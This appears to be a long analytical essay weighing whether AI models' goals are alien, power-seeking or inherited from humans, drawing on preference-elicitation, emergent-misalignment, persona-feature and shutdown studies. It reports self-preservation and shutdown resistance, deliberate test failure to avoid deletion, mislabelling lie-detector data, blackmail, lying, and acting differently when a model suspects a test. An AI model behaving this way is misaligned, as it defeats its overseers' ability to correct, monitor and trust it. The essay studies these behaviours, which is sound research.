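Carlsmith thinks the evidence from actual models should make people less worried about alien motives. Researchers who look inside these models often find representations people can recognise. Fairly basic training with human ratings has produced quite human-like, well-intentioned behaviour that carries over reasonably well to situations unlike those in training. He thinks someone who regarded these systems as deeply alien would not have expected that.

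In tests, models have deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and resisted being shut down. But Carlsmith observes that they have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as being helpful, preventing harm, finishing the task or playing a character they had slipped into. In some cases they may have come to value power or survival for its own sake, which is also a familiar motive. When he wrote, he knew of no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a really strange goal, though he added that this "could change fast".

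He also accuses pessimists of counting only the evidence that suits them. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users and declared its love for a journalist. Pessimists took this as a sign that alignment is hard, but the rarity of such incidents did not make them think it was any easier.

The charge is logically fair, but a good case and a bad case need not count equally. Suppose an AI with strange drives would behave well in 98% of conversations and a truly kind one in 99.9%. A bad conversation is then 20 times as likely to come from the strange AI (2% against 0.1%), while a good one is only about 1.02 times as likely to come from the kind AI. It would take about 156 good conversations to cancel out one bad one. Real models have had far more than 156 good conversations for every bad one, but most were similar to each other and to the training, so they do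 not provide 156 separate pieces of evidence. Good behaviour in unfamiliar situations is much stronger evidence, because a strange AI would be more likely to slip there.

Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because it could be acting that way for reasons unrelated to niceness.

Carlsmith cautions that researchers are more likely to notice and report the representations they can understand, so findings of human-like concepts may make models seem more human-like than they are. Reading transcripts of a model's private reasoning in tests for scheming gave him a creepy sense of a "strange, alien mind". He thinks it quite plausible that people who really understood today's models would find the models' motives very strange, and that these motives would lead to alien behaviour in many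 realistic situations. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether strange motives would be fatal.

### Alien drives or human ones?

Barnett and colleagues are far less sympathetic, saying that the book offers parables instead of evidence and that its theory makes no testable predictions about any system before superintelligence. They argue that bad behaviour by an AI would confirm the theory, but good behaviour wouldn't count against it because the AI may only be playing a role. They compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. That motive would explain the cookies, as would many others, but nobody takes it seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

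The closest thing to evidence they found was a list of six kinds of incident in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the book's website:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, blackmailed and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- Nine out of ten models in a fictional test by Anthropic were willing to let a person die to avoid being replaced.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks.
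- Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, and in some cases suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this behaviour is what we would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that every example is distinctly human. People blackmail, cheat, flatter and kill to save themselves, and Hitler was a real person. They argue that these examples support a theory of "human drives", and that such behaviour is rare in AIs, as it is in people.

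They are right about most of the list, but the same page gives other examples that are harder to call human. Conversations between models can turn into gibberish. GPT-5 wrote terrible prose that other models judged delightful. A version of Claude playing Minecraft kept walling players into a small box to protect them. Specially designed messages can also make models abandon their rules. Barnett and colleagues dismiss this last kind of evidence because they see no reason why a superintelligence would live in a world full of messages designed to trick it. Yudkowsky and Soares think strange and stressful situations are the best place to look, because an AI's real drives would differ there from those its makers intended.

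The cookie example also overlooks two differences between a coworker and an AI. People know a great deal about why coworkers bring cookies, because they are human themselves. And an AI, unlike a coworker, has been through training that kept changing its network until it behaved as intended. Its kind behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of generosity than a coworker's cookies are, though this doesn't make a plot likely.

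The complaint about testing is partly justified. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how capable an AI must be before its drives diverge from human ones, so good behaviour by existing models is only weak evidence against them. They do, however, accept some experimental results as evidence. Researchers found that training a model to write flawed code also made it praise Nazis. This suggested that models learn good behaviours together and bad behaviours together, so teaching one virtue might also teach others. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* calls this "a positive update, albeit a minor one". One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay defended the book, saying that we should expect some dangers to appear only in very capable systems, and that a sound argument for them still has value even if nobody can test it yet.

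The theory of human drives has the same weakness, because almost any misdeed by an AI will resemble something a human once did. A better test would look for behaviour that only one of the two theories allows. An AI that secretly gathered power for a long-term purpose no human has ever had would be strong evidence for alien drives. If models kept failing only in familiar ways as they became much more capable and spent more of their training on tasks than on human text, that would be evidence against alien drives.

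Even if training gave an AI human drives, that would not make a handover safe. Another reader called the dispute about alien preferences a red herring, since an ordinary selfish person who became superintelligent could also cause a disaster.

### Do values come with the words?

Heylighen argues that language models learn human values along with human knowledge, because people who write for others mostly describe and recommend things their readers will find acceptable. A model asked to finish the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose a word like "wrong", because that is how people finish it.

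This explains why models give decent answers by default, but which answer is plausible depends on the context. If the speaker is a murderer in a crime novel, a good predictor has to give the murderer's answer. Pre-training therefore teaches a model to express the values of many kinds of people, from saints to killers, as the context requires, and something else has to determine which values it acts on.

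Yudkowsky and Soares compare a model to an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. Doing so would not make her drunk, and she would predict them less well if she were. People often predict someone's anger by imagining being angry themselves, but that works because human brains are alike. A network that starts out unlike any human can't use this method. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, they imagine a company training an AI only on humanity's kindest words. They write that they might cry at what it said, but "it wouldn't be real".

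The example shows that a good predictor need not share the feelings it predicts. It is less convincing as evidence that an AI has separate goals behind its performance. The actress had desires of her own before she walked into the bar, but a network starts as random weights and has none. Everything that drives it comes from training, much of it on human text, so it may have no goals apart from those of the characters it plays. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that some mechanism must determine which character the AI plays, and that nobody knows what drives that mechanism.

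Heylighen thinks models have only "acquired preferences", which they apply when a prompt calls for them, whereas living things have "inherent values" that grow out of the need to stay alive. He finds this reassuring, because a system that never had to compete for food or mates has no reason to crave power. But it is a problem for a human-centred handover, because an AI that governs for centuries can't rely on a human to supply the right prompt. Its values would have to hold steady whatever it was reading or doing.

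### Do different minds learn the same concepts?

Even if models do not inherit human values from text, they might arrive at human concepts by learning about the same world. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that neural networks trained in different ways are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026). One suggested reason is that networks are biased towards simple structures. Another is that few representations of the world work for many tasks, so networks that must do more tasks have fewer ways to differ.

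To measure how similarly two networks represent things, researchers show both the same items. Each network turns an item into a long list of numbers, which serve as coordinates in a space where items the network treats as similar lie close together. The researchers compare each item's nearest neighbours in the two networks. If the three nearest to "dog" are "wolf", "fox" and "cat" in one network and "wolf", "cat" and "horse" in the other, the networks share two neighbours out of three. Averaging this share over all the items gives a score between 0 and 1.

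Some of the early evidence was misleading. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Wider networks score higher on several standard similarity measures even when they are unrelated, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the items, so that "dog" in one network might be paired with "teapot" in the other, and measured the scores that resulted. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

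You, Jang and colleagues (2026) then showed in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They connected all of a network's items using links with the shortest possible total length, and counted how many of the same links appeared in another network. More capable models generally agreed more on this measure too, even after the correction for chance. When the researchers also required the links to have similar lengths, the agreement became much weaker, and so did its tendency to grow with capability.

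So networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as related, but much less so in how closely related they represent them to be. These tests used images, video and text, and moral concepts may behave differently. If they behave the same way, an AI and its makers might agree that a white lie is related to both tact and fraud, but disagree about which it is closer to. Many moral disagreements between people take this form.

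A similar structure does not guarantee the same meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the hypothesis to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose something inside a model becomes active whenever the model reads an honest answer, and also whenever the model reads a dishonest answer that looks honest. This activity could represent honesty, in which case it is sometimes mistaken, or it could represent the appearance of honesty, in which case it is always correct. Even a perfect match between the structures of two networks would not settle which of these it represents.

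Models can also share information without using it in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the models' internal states was 0.875 in the earlier layers, which take in the problem, but only 0.274 in the later layers, which produce the answer. The models also shared some information about whether they were going to answer correctly, but they hardly relied on it. When Usama and Chang removed it, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers changed.

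The 0.875 probably exaggerates how much the models had learned in common. Usama and Chang found that untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 against one another on the same measure, while trained ones averaged 0.612. Gröger and colleagues warn about this kind of inflation. The study also concerns reasoning and doesn't directly test motives. But it does show that finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model acts on it.

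Yudkowsky and Soares accept that models have a concept of goodness, but doubt that it matches ours closely enough for a superintelligence to pursue. They mention an older model that refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that this was unethical. Even if the concept were right, they say, nobody knows how to make it govern everything an AI does. Shared concepts make this easier because developers can describe what they want in terms the model understands, which was not possible in evolution. But a model that has learned from people has also learned about status, revenge and flattery, and it could take its goals from any of these.

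## What do the goals of present AI models look like?

Researchers look for the goals of existing models by offering them choices, retraining them on unusual material and threatening to switch them off. These experiments bear on the handover dispute because three views of where an AI's goals come from imply different results.

| View | What models would want | What would change as models became more capable |
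|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary goals | Odd things that no human wants, differing from model to model | The oddities would show more clearly, and models would not grow alike |
| Capability-serving goals | Power, survival or intelligence for its own sake | These wants would grow stronger in nearly every model |
| Inherited goals | What people want, including status, revenge and self-preservation | Models would grow alike, because they learn from much the same human writing |

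Some behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, fits all three views. A model might resist in order to finish its task, because it values survival for its own sake, or because it is acting as a frightened person would. To tell these explanations apart, a test has to distinguish the model's final goals from the goals it pursues as a means to them.

Ordinary behaviour in present models is also only weak evidence against the first two views. Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange drives to appear mainly when an AI gains options it lacked in training, and Land predicts which goals will survive long competition. Clear signs of strange or power-hungry goals in present models would be strong evidence for both views.

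### Turning choices into a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt to measure what models want. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which event each would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first one would cancel out.

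For each pair, this gives the share of the time that the model picked x over y. The researchers looked for a set of utilities that would explain all the shares at once. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The chance of picking x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the number is 1, and the model should pick x about 84% of the time. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the model's preferences are coherent.

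Larger models had more coherent preferences. Fewer than 1% of cases in the largest models were circular. Larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, as the standard model of rational choice requires. When asked an open question, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

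Some of the preferences were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a but their values of b differ by 2.3a, ten lives in one are worth as much as one life in the other, since ln(10) ≈ 2.3. GPT-4o's choices implied roughly that rate between the United States and Japan, with the Japanese life worth more. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Asked directly, it may deny that it prefers one country's people to another's.

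These results fit the inherited view better than the arbitrary one. The models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. Ranking nations and putting oneself first are familiar human vices, though few Americans would rank nations this way.

The evidence on power is mixed. More capable models more strongly disliked outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, the opposite of what the capability-serving view predicts. Models moderately liked outcomes in which an AI gains power without force, but this preference did not grow with capability. Some models also leaned towards outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves would spread. Larger models were more opposed to having different values in the future, but almost any agent with goals has a reason to keep its values, so this does not favour one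 view over another. Mazeika and colleagues did not find models actively resisting such changes.

### Do the preferences survive rewording?

A preference is hardly a goal if it disappears when the question is reworded. Some of the preferences researchers have tested do persist. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes questions in which a model must choose what to rescue first, such as a dog or a watercolour when both are out in the rain. The researchers reworded 262 of these questions and found no reliable change in how often any of the four models put the living creature first.

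Weaker preferences are less stable. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates how much models would pay for features such as a better view or a higher floor. The estimates for GPT-4o varied somewhat between versions of the question, and one estimate for a higher floor was close to zero. The estimates for a Llama model were the least stable.

Changing a question's wording from gains to losses has a much larger effect. "A hundred of the 300 patients will live" and "200 of the 300 patients will die" describe the same treatment, but people take more risks when they are thinking about the deaths. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found the same tendency in three models. A model's answers disagreed about 7% of the time when the researchers repeated a question in the same frame, and about 34% of the time when they switched between gains and losses. A more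 conversational style did not change the overall effect.

This makes it harder to treat a fitted utility function as the model's real goal, since the function depends partly on how the researchers described the outcomes. But this kind of inconsistency is very human. An agent that only wanted as many living patients as possible, or as many paperclips, would have no reason to care how someone described the number.

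### Do the preferences lead to action?

Even a stable preference may have no effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the forced-choice method with seven models and again found coherent preferences. The fitted utilities predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranked highly.

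Each model wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of lives in some country. In one version of the task the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges, who did not know about the outcomes, compared the two entries.

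The judges preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better. A preference that looks shocking in a table of exchange rates may therefore be more like an opinion the model gives when asked.

The models responded to what the imaginary sponsor promised to fund, even if they had no reason to believe the sponsor existed. When the cause was plainly harmful, their entries got worse and won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached. Developers train models not to help with harmful projects, and that aversion affected the models' work, while their ranking of nations did not.

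### A villain from insecure code

Researchers can also change a model slightly and see what else changes with it. The best-known example is the flawed-code experiment, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a minor piece of good news. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with a program containing a security hole. None of the examples mentioned the holes.

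The retrained model gave vicious answers to questions unrelated to code. These included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and advice to a user tired of their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a set of 48. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) explains why the figures differ. The team that ran the tests picked the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but had fixed the set of 48 in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how often the model gave such answers.

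Several comparisons help show what caused the change. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. Models trained to comply with dangerous requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, so the insecure code did more than remove the model's safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a test that compared versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. All four models became less aligned after training on the insecure code.

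Training a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that this doesn't happen if the user explicitly asks for insecure code, even when the answers used in training are the same. They compare it to praising a child for bullying, which may teach the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which may teach the child to act.

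The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights. The models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so the researchers could avoid the misalignment by stopping the training early, while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task.

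However, a model can pass the usual tests and still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations appeared aligned when asked standard questions. When they were told they were coding assistants, misaligned answers reappeared, and these were more common in models trained on mixtures with more insecure code.

### The characters behind it

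In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside GPT-4o for the cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler features. Researchers can then guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. The team compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad code or bad advice, and searched about 2.1 million features for those that had changed and affected the model's behaviour.

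The most powerful feature was one the researchers named the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and suppressing it made a misaligned one behave better. Several of the other strongest features were about sarcasm. Another model, which the team had rewarded for bad answers, sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" character.

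In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four open models to their likely origins. They searched a million web pages of the kind used in pre-training and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic base a general account on results like these. In pre-training, a network learns to imitate many characters, from real people to fictional robots. Later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

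A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could explain the insecure code result. Suppose the network starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is careful rather than malicious. A malicious programmer would put a security hole in half of his programs, and a careful one in 1 of every 100. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after two of them the odds favour malice by 2.5 to 1. If the user had asked for the security hole, either character would have supplied it, so the odds would not change. Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that misalignment comes late in training is slightly puzzling on this account, since one might expect the odds of malice to rise from the start. But training changes a network much more gradually than this calculation suggests.

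The character that emerged from training on insecure code was a human villain, or at least a villain from human stories. Betley and colleagues got a similar result by training a model on numbers such as 666 and 1488, which are sinister only to someone who knows about the devil and neo-Nazis. Wang and colleagues almost completely reversed the misalignment with 120 examples of secure code. That would be surprising if the first round of training had created strange new drives, but much less so if it had only brought out a character the model had already learned.

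A model can pick up even an apparent wish to make paperclips from human writing. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought in which it was hiding a goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded that goal, but it had presumably read many discussions of AI risk in which a dangerous AI wants paperclips. A model's claim to have an absurd goal is therefore not good evidence that it has one.

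Anthropic's researchers expect dangerous behaviour by such systems to come from recognisable traits like ambition, paranoia or resentment. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. These are familiar kinds of business misconduct, and the model was pursuing a goal that people gave it.

*The persona selection model* is less sure that the Assistant's character explains everything. On one view, the network only runs the character, as a computer runs a simulation, and has no purposes of its own. On another, the network has its own inscrutable goals and plays the Assistant because that is useful. The paper also shares Carlsmith's worry that researchers mostly notice the features they can interpret. Anthropic's summary adds the worry that longer and more intensive training after pre-training could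 make AIs less like human characters.

Some AI behaviour already looks odd. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, one Claude model privately agreed, then told the user it was incorrect, and then said it was true. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limited skill at playing a human-like character. That may be right, but it makes their account hard to refute, because almost any strange behaviour could count as playing the character badly. Barnett and colleagues make a similar criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory.

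### Steady goals or a hot mess?

All three views assume that a model has fairly settled goals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' errors look like the steady pursuit of something or like confusion. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that outputs 14 every time has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so it scores 0. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is right, so all of its error comes from variance and it scores 1. Their main measure applies the same idea to probabilities in multiple-choice questions.

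Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and several Qwen3 models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question.

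The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers separately trained networks to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards a target. As the networks got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AIs will cause something like industrial accidents more often than they will steadily pursue a bad goal.

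That prediction goes well beyond the evidence. A model can pick the same wrong answer in a physics test every time without having that answer as a goal, so bias in an exam is a poor proxy for a misaligned goal. Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can also rise because bias is falling faster than variance. If a model's total error falls from 40 to 10 while its incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, bias falls from 20 to 2 and variance from 20 to 8. And an agent can vary its actions while keeping a fixed aim, as a burglar does when he tries different windows.

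Newer systems can also pursue one goal for longer. The Gemini agents that beat Minecraft, for example, did so for more than a day. This fits another finding by Hägele and colleagues, that models become more coherent when they can correct errors. When the researchers averaged many answers from o4-mini, its variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. They warn that an AI acting in the world often cannot undo its mistakes. They also warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as other errors shrink.

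Their results are still a useful warning against attributing everything a model does to a single goal. Even the version of GPT-4o that produced text in favour of enslaving humanity gave ordinary answers most of the time.

### Survival as a means or an end

The capability-serving view predicts that models will come to value power or survival for its own sake. Shutdown experiments test this most directly, but many do not distinguish a model that values staying on for its own sake from one that stays on to achieve another goal.

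*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the most thorough early test of whether models resist being shut down, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the script 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

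A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models to comply with the shutdown by continuing to ask for the next problem. None of them resisted, even when the team explained that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that valued its survival for its own sake should have resisted that more strongly, so in these cases the models seem to have avoided shutdown mainly because they had been told to finish the problems.

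*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models in a wider range of situations. In each of 142 scenarios, a simulated person leaves the model to make a decision about itself. For example, an AI in a hospital pharmacy discovers that its own dose checks are faulty, and reporting the fault will get it deactivated. The researchers counted an episode as self-preservation if the model acted to prevent, delay or reverse its shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever its reason. AI judges rated the model's behaviour, and a separate check of its action records showed whether it had taken the necessary step.

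Models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of nearly 7,000 episodes, and in 70% of those the necessary step never happened. They resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69% of such episodes. Every model did this at least sometimes, which looks at first like evidence of a general desire for power.

To find out what the models were protecting, Zhang and colleagues wrote pairs of scenarios that asked for the same decision but changed who would bear the cost:

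| Decision | Condition | Share of episodes with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts honestly to train a lie detector | The detector will monitor the model itself | 21% mislabelled |
| | It will monitor another AI or a human employee | 7% mislabelled |
| Take a short knowledge test honestly | A high score means replacement and deletion | 24% failed on purpose |
| | The score has no such consequence | 5% failed on purpose |
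| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds nothing that others need | 10% resisted |
| | It holds a free clinic's only copy of its notes | 54% resisted |

In the first two cases, models behaved worse when they themselves had something to lose. In the third, they mostly protected the clinic. In another pair, models resisted a budget cut at least as often when it would remove ordinary software (64%) as when it would remove them (51%). So an apparent survival instinct is often concern for a task or for other people, though some of it does seem to be concern for the model itself.

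The reasons models gave fit this pattern. They mentioned their own fate in 37% of the episodes with self-preservation, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of all episodes in which models cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the model, the share citing the task halved and the shares citing other reasons did not change.

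This is the best evidence so far that some present models treat their own continuation as more than a means to the assigned task, but it does not show that they value it for the sake of capability. The inherited view explains the result just as well, since a person would also fail a test to avoid being killed, and a robot in a story might too. A model might also try to survive so that it can keep pursuing some other goal it has not mentioned.

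Self-preservation also did not grow steadily with capability. The rate was 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro but 4% for the newer Gemini 4 Argon. It was 61% for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, while the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. Developers may have trained the behaviour out of their best models, which would show that intelligence does not inevitably produce it. Alternatively, those models may have become better at hiding it.

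Some details weaken the headline figure. Haiku's usual fault was delaying, and in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the human, which many people would consider polite. Some models ended the conversation early because they lacked skill. The simulated person also stayed silent after handing over the decision, whereas a real person might have objected.

### When the model knows it is a test

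A model may behave differently if it detects that nobody will really switch it off. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Claude Opus 4 had the chance to blackmail someone. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

In their own study, suspicion of a test made less difference. The researchers could read the private reasoning of three models, and two of these called almost every episode a test and still protected themselves. Where the researchers told models outright that they were being evaluated, self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. Test awareness therefore probably did not cause the bad behaviour, but it could explain some of the good behaviour. A model that recognised the test and behaved well to look safe would have scored as well as Gemini 4 Argon did.

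Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in everyday use. A test in which an AI learns that it will be deleted and finds that nobody is watching resembles many science fiction stories. If models choose a character to fit the context, some may be playing the AI in that kind of story, and might never behave that way in an office. However, an AI that controlled real systems could do real damage while playing a part.

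What models write is also an unreliable guide. In Zhang and colleagues' episodes of self-preservation, the model's words matched its actions in only 43% of cases. In 35% it promised to take the necessary step but never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken a step that it had not. These problems could get worse as AI improves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how oversight might weaken.

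No experiment has given a model the options a superintelligence would have. The models in these studies could fail a quiz, stall a shutdown or write a bad essay, but they could not redesign themselves or change the world so much that nobody could correct them. The evidence that their goals are mostly inherited from humans comes from situations fairly similar to the human situations they learned from. New options could expose a difference that these tests missed, just as sucralose showed that the human taste for sweetness can be satisfied without calories.

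## How human would the goals have to be for a handover to go well?

Current AI models seem to have learned most of their goals from people, but only roughly, and a superintelligence might learn them no more accurately. Whether that is good enough depends on what people let the AI do. A small flaw in its goals may be harmless if it only gives advice, but ruinous if it rebuilds the world to suit those goals.

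### Almost right and worth nothing

Value fragility is the claim that optimising hard for almost-right values yields a future worth almost nothing by human standards. Suppose a good life needs both pleasure, x, and freedom, y, and its value is √(x·y). An AI has one unit of resources to divide between them. Spending half on each gives the highest possible value, √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. If the AI is right to value pleasure but gives no weight to freedom, it spends everything on x, and the value is √(1 × 0) = 0.

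An AI that cares about both pleasure (x) and freedom (y), but in the wrong proportions, does much better than one that cares only about pleasure. If it maximises x^0.9 × y^0.1, it spends 90% on pleasure and 10% on freedom. The value, √(xy), is then √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, or 60% of the best possible. Fragility also depends on whether the things people value can replace one another. If the value of a life were x + y instead, an AI that cared only about pleasure would do as well as any other.

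Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's original examples, in each of which a civilisation lacks one human trait. Without boredom, it might replay one perfect experience for ever. Without a wish for contact with reality, it might put everyone in machines that produce pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, it might be full of activity that nobody is there to enjoy. The AI researcher Katja Grace has objected that these are fairly unusual kinds of small mistake.

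A more general argument starts from Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. Guests who smile are usually happy, so a host who tries to get more smiles will usually throw a better party. A superintelligence that searched for the arrangement of matter with the most smiles would probably find one with no happy people in it. Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, because somebody still has to explain when and why aiming at the measure stops producing what it was meant to track.

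Yudkowsky himself now puts less weight on value fragility. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says his book with Soares does not rely much on it, because he expects current methods to miss more than one ingredient of human values.

### The form of an AI's concern

An AI might have a project of its own and also care a little about people. Suppose it gives humans a share h of all resources, keeps 1 − h, and maximises

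(1 − h) + w × ln(h)

where w measures how much it cares about humans. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the human share pleases the AI equally, so the first crumbs matter most. Giving slightly more costs it 1 per unit and gains it w/h per unit. It therefore stops when w/h = 1, which means that h = w.

If w is 0.001, humans get a thousandth of everything. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cites an estimate that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, so a thousandth would be 4 million galaxies. If w were one in a billion, humans would still get four galaxies.

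Now suppose the AI maximises

(1 − h) + w × h

The AI values a unit in its own hands at 1 and a unit in human hands at w, so it loses 1 and gains w for each unit it gives away. If w is below 1, even at 0.999, it gives humans nothing.

The logarithm is a generous assumption, because ln(h) falls without limit as h approaches zero, so this AI would give up almost anything to prevent human extinction. A more cautious version replaces ln(h) with ln(1 + h/c), where c is a small amount. Humans then get w − c if w is larger than c, and nothing otherwise. If c is a millionth, humans still get nearly a thousandth of everything when w is a thousandth, but they get nothing when w is half a millionth. One reader of the essay had a similar worry and called the balance that keeps people alive "very fragile".

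Nobody knows which form training would produce. Human writing often expresses concern that has diminishing returns. People will go to some trouble to save the last hundred tigers, but much less to add a hundred to a healthy population. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AIs might feel about us as we would about a civilisation of octopuses, which most people would save if doing so were easy and safe. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' choices about human lives, and these followed a logarithm, so they also had diminishing returns. But those choices were answers to questions, and Zhou and Ackerman found that such preferences hardly affect how hard a model works.

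Training on scores, by contrast, pushes towards open-ended goals, because a higher score is always better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more matter and energy. But the AI in the logarithmic example also has an open-ended drive, and it still leaves humans a share. Such a drive is fatal only if no other drive protects people, or if the protective one is too weak.

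The outcome also depends on exactly what the AI cares about. An AI that wanted to preserve "humanity" using as few resources as possible might let everyone die and recreate the species later from genetic data and internet archives, which an AI that cared about the people now alive would not do. Another reader pointed out that machines built around the Sun would block the Earth's light unless the AI deliberately left a gap, and that people have often failed to make such allowances for indigenous peoples and other species.

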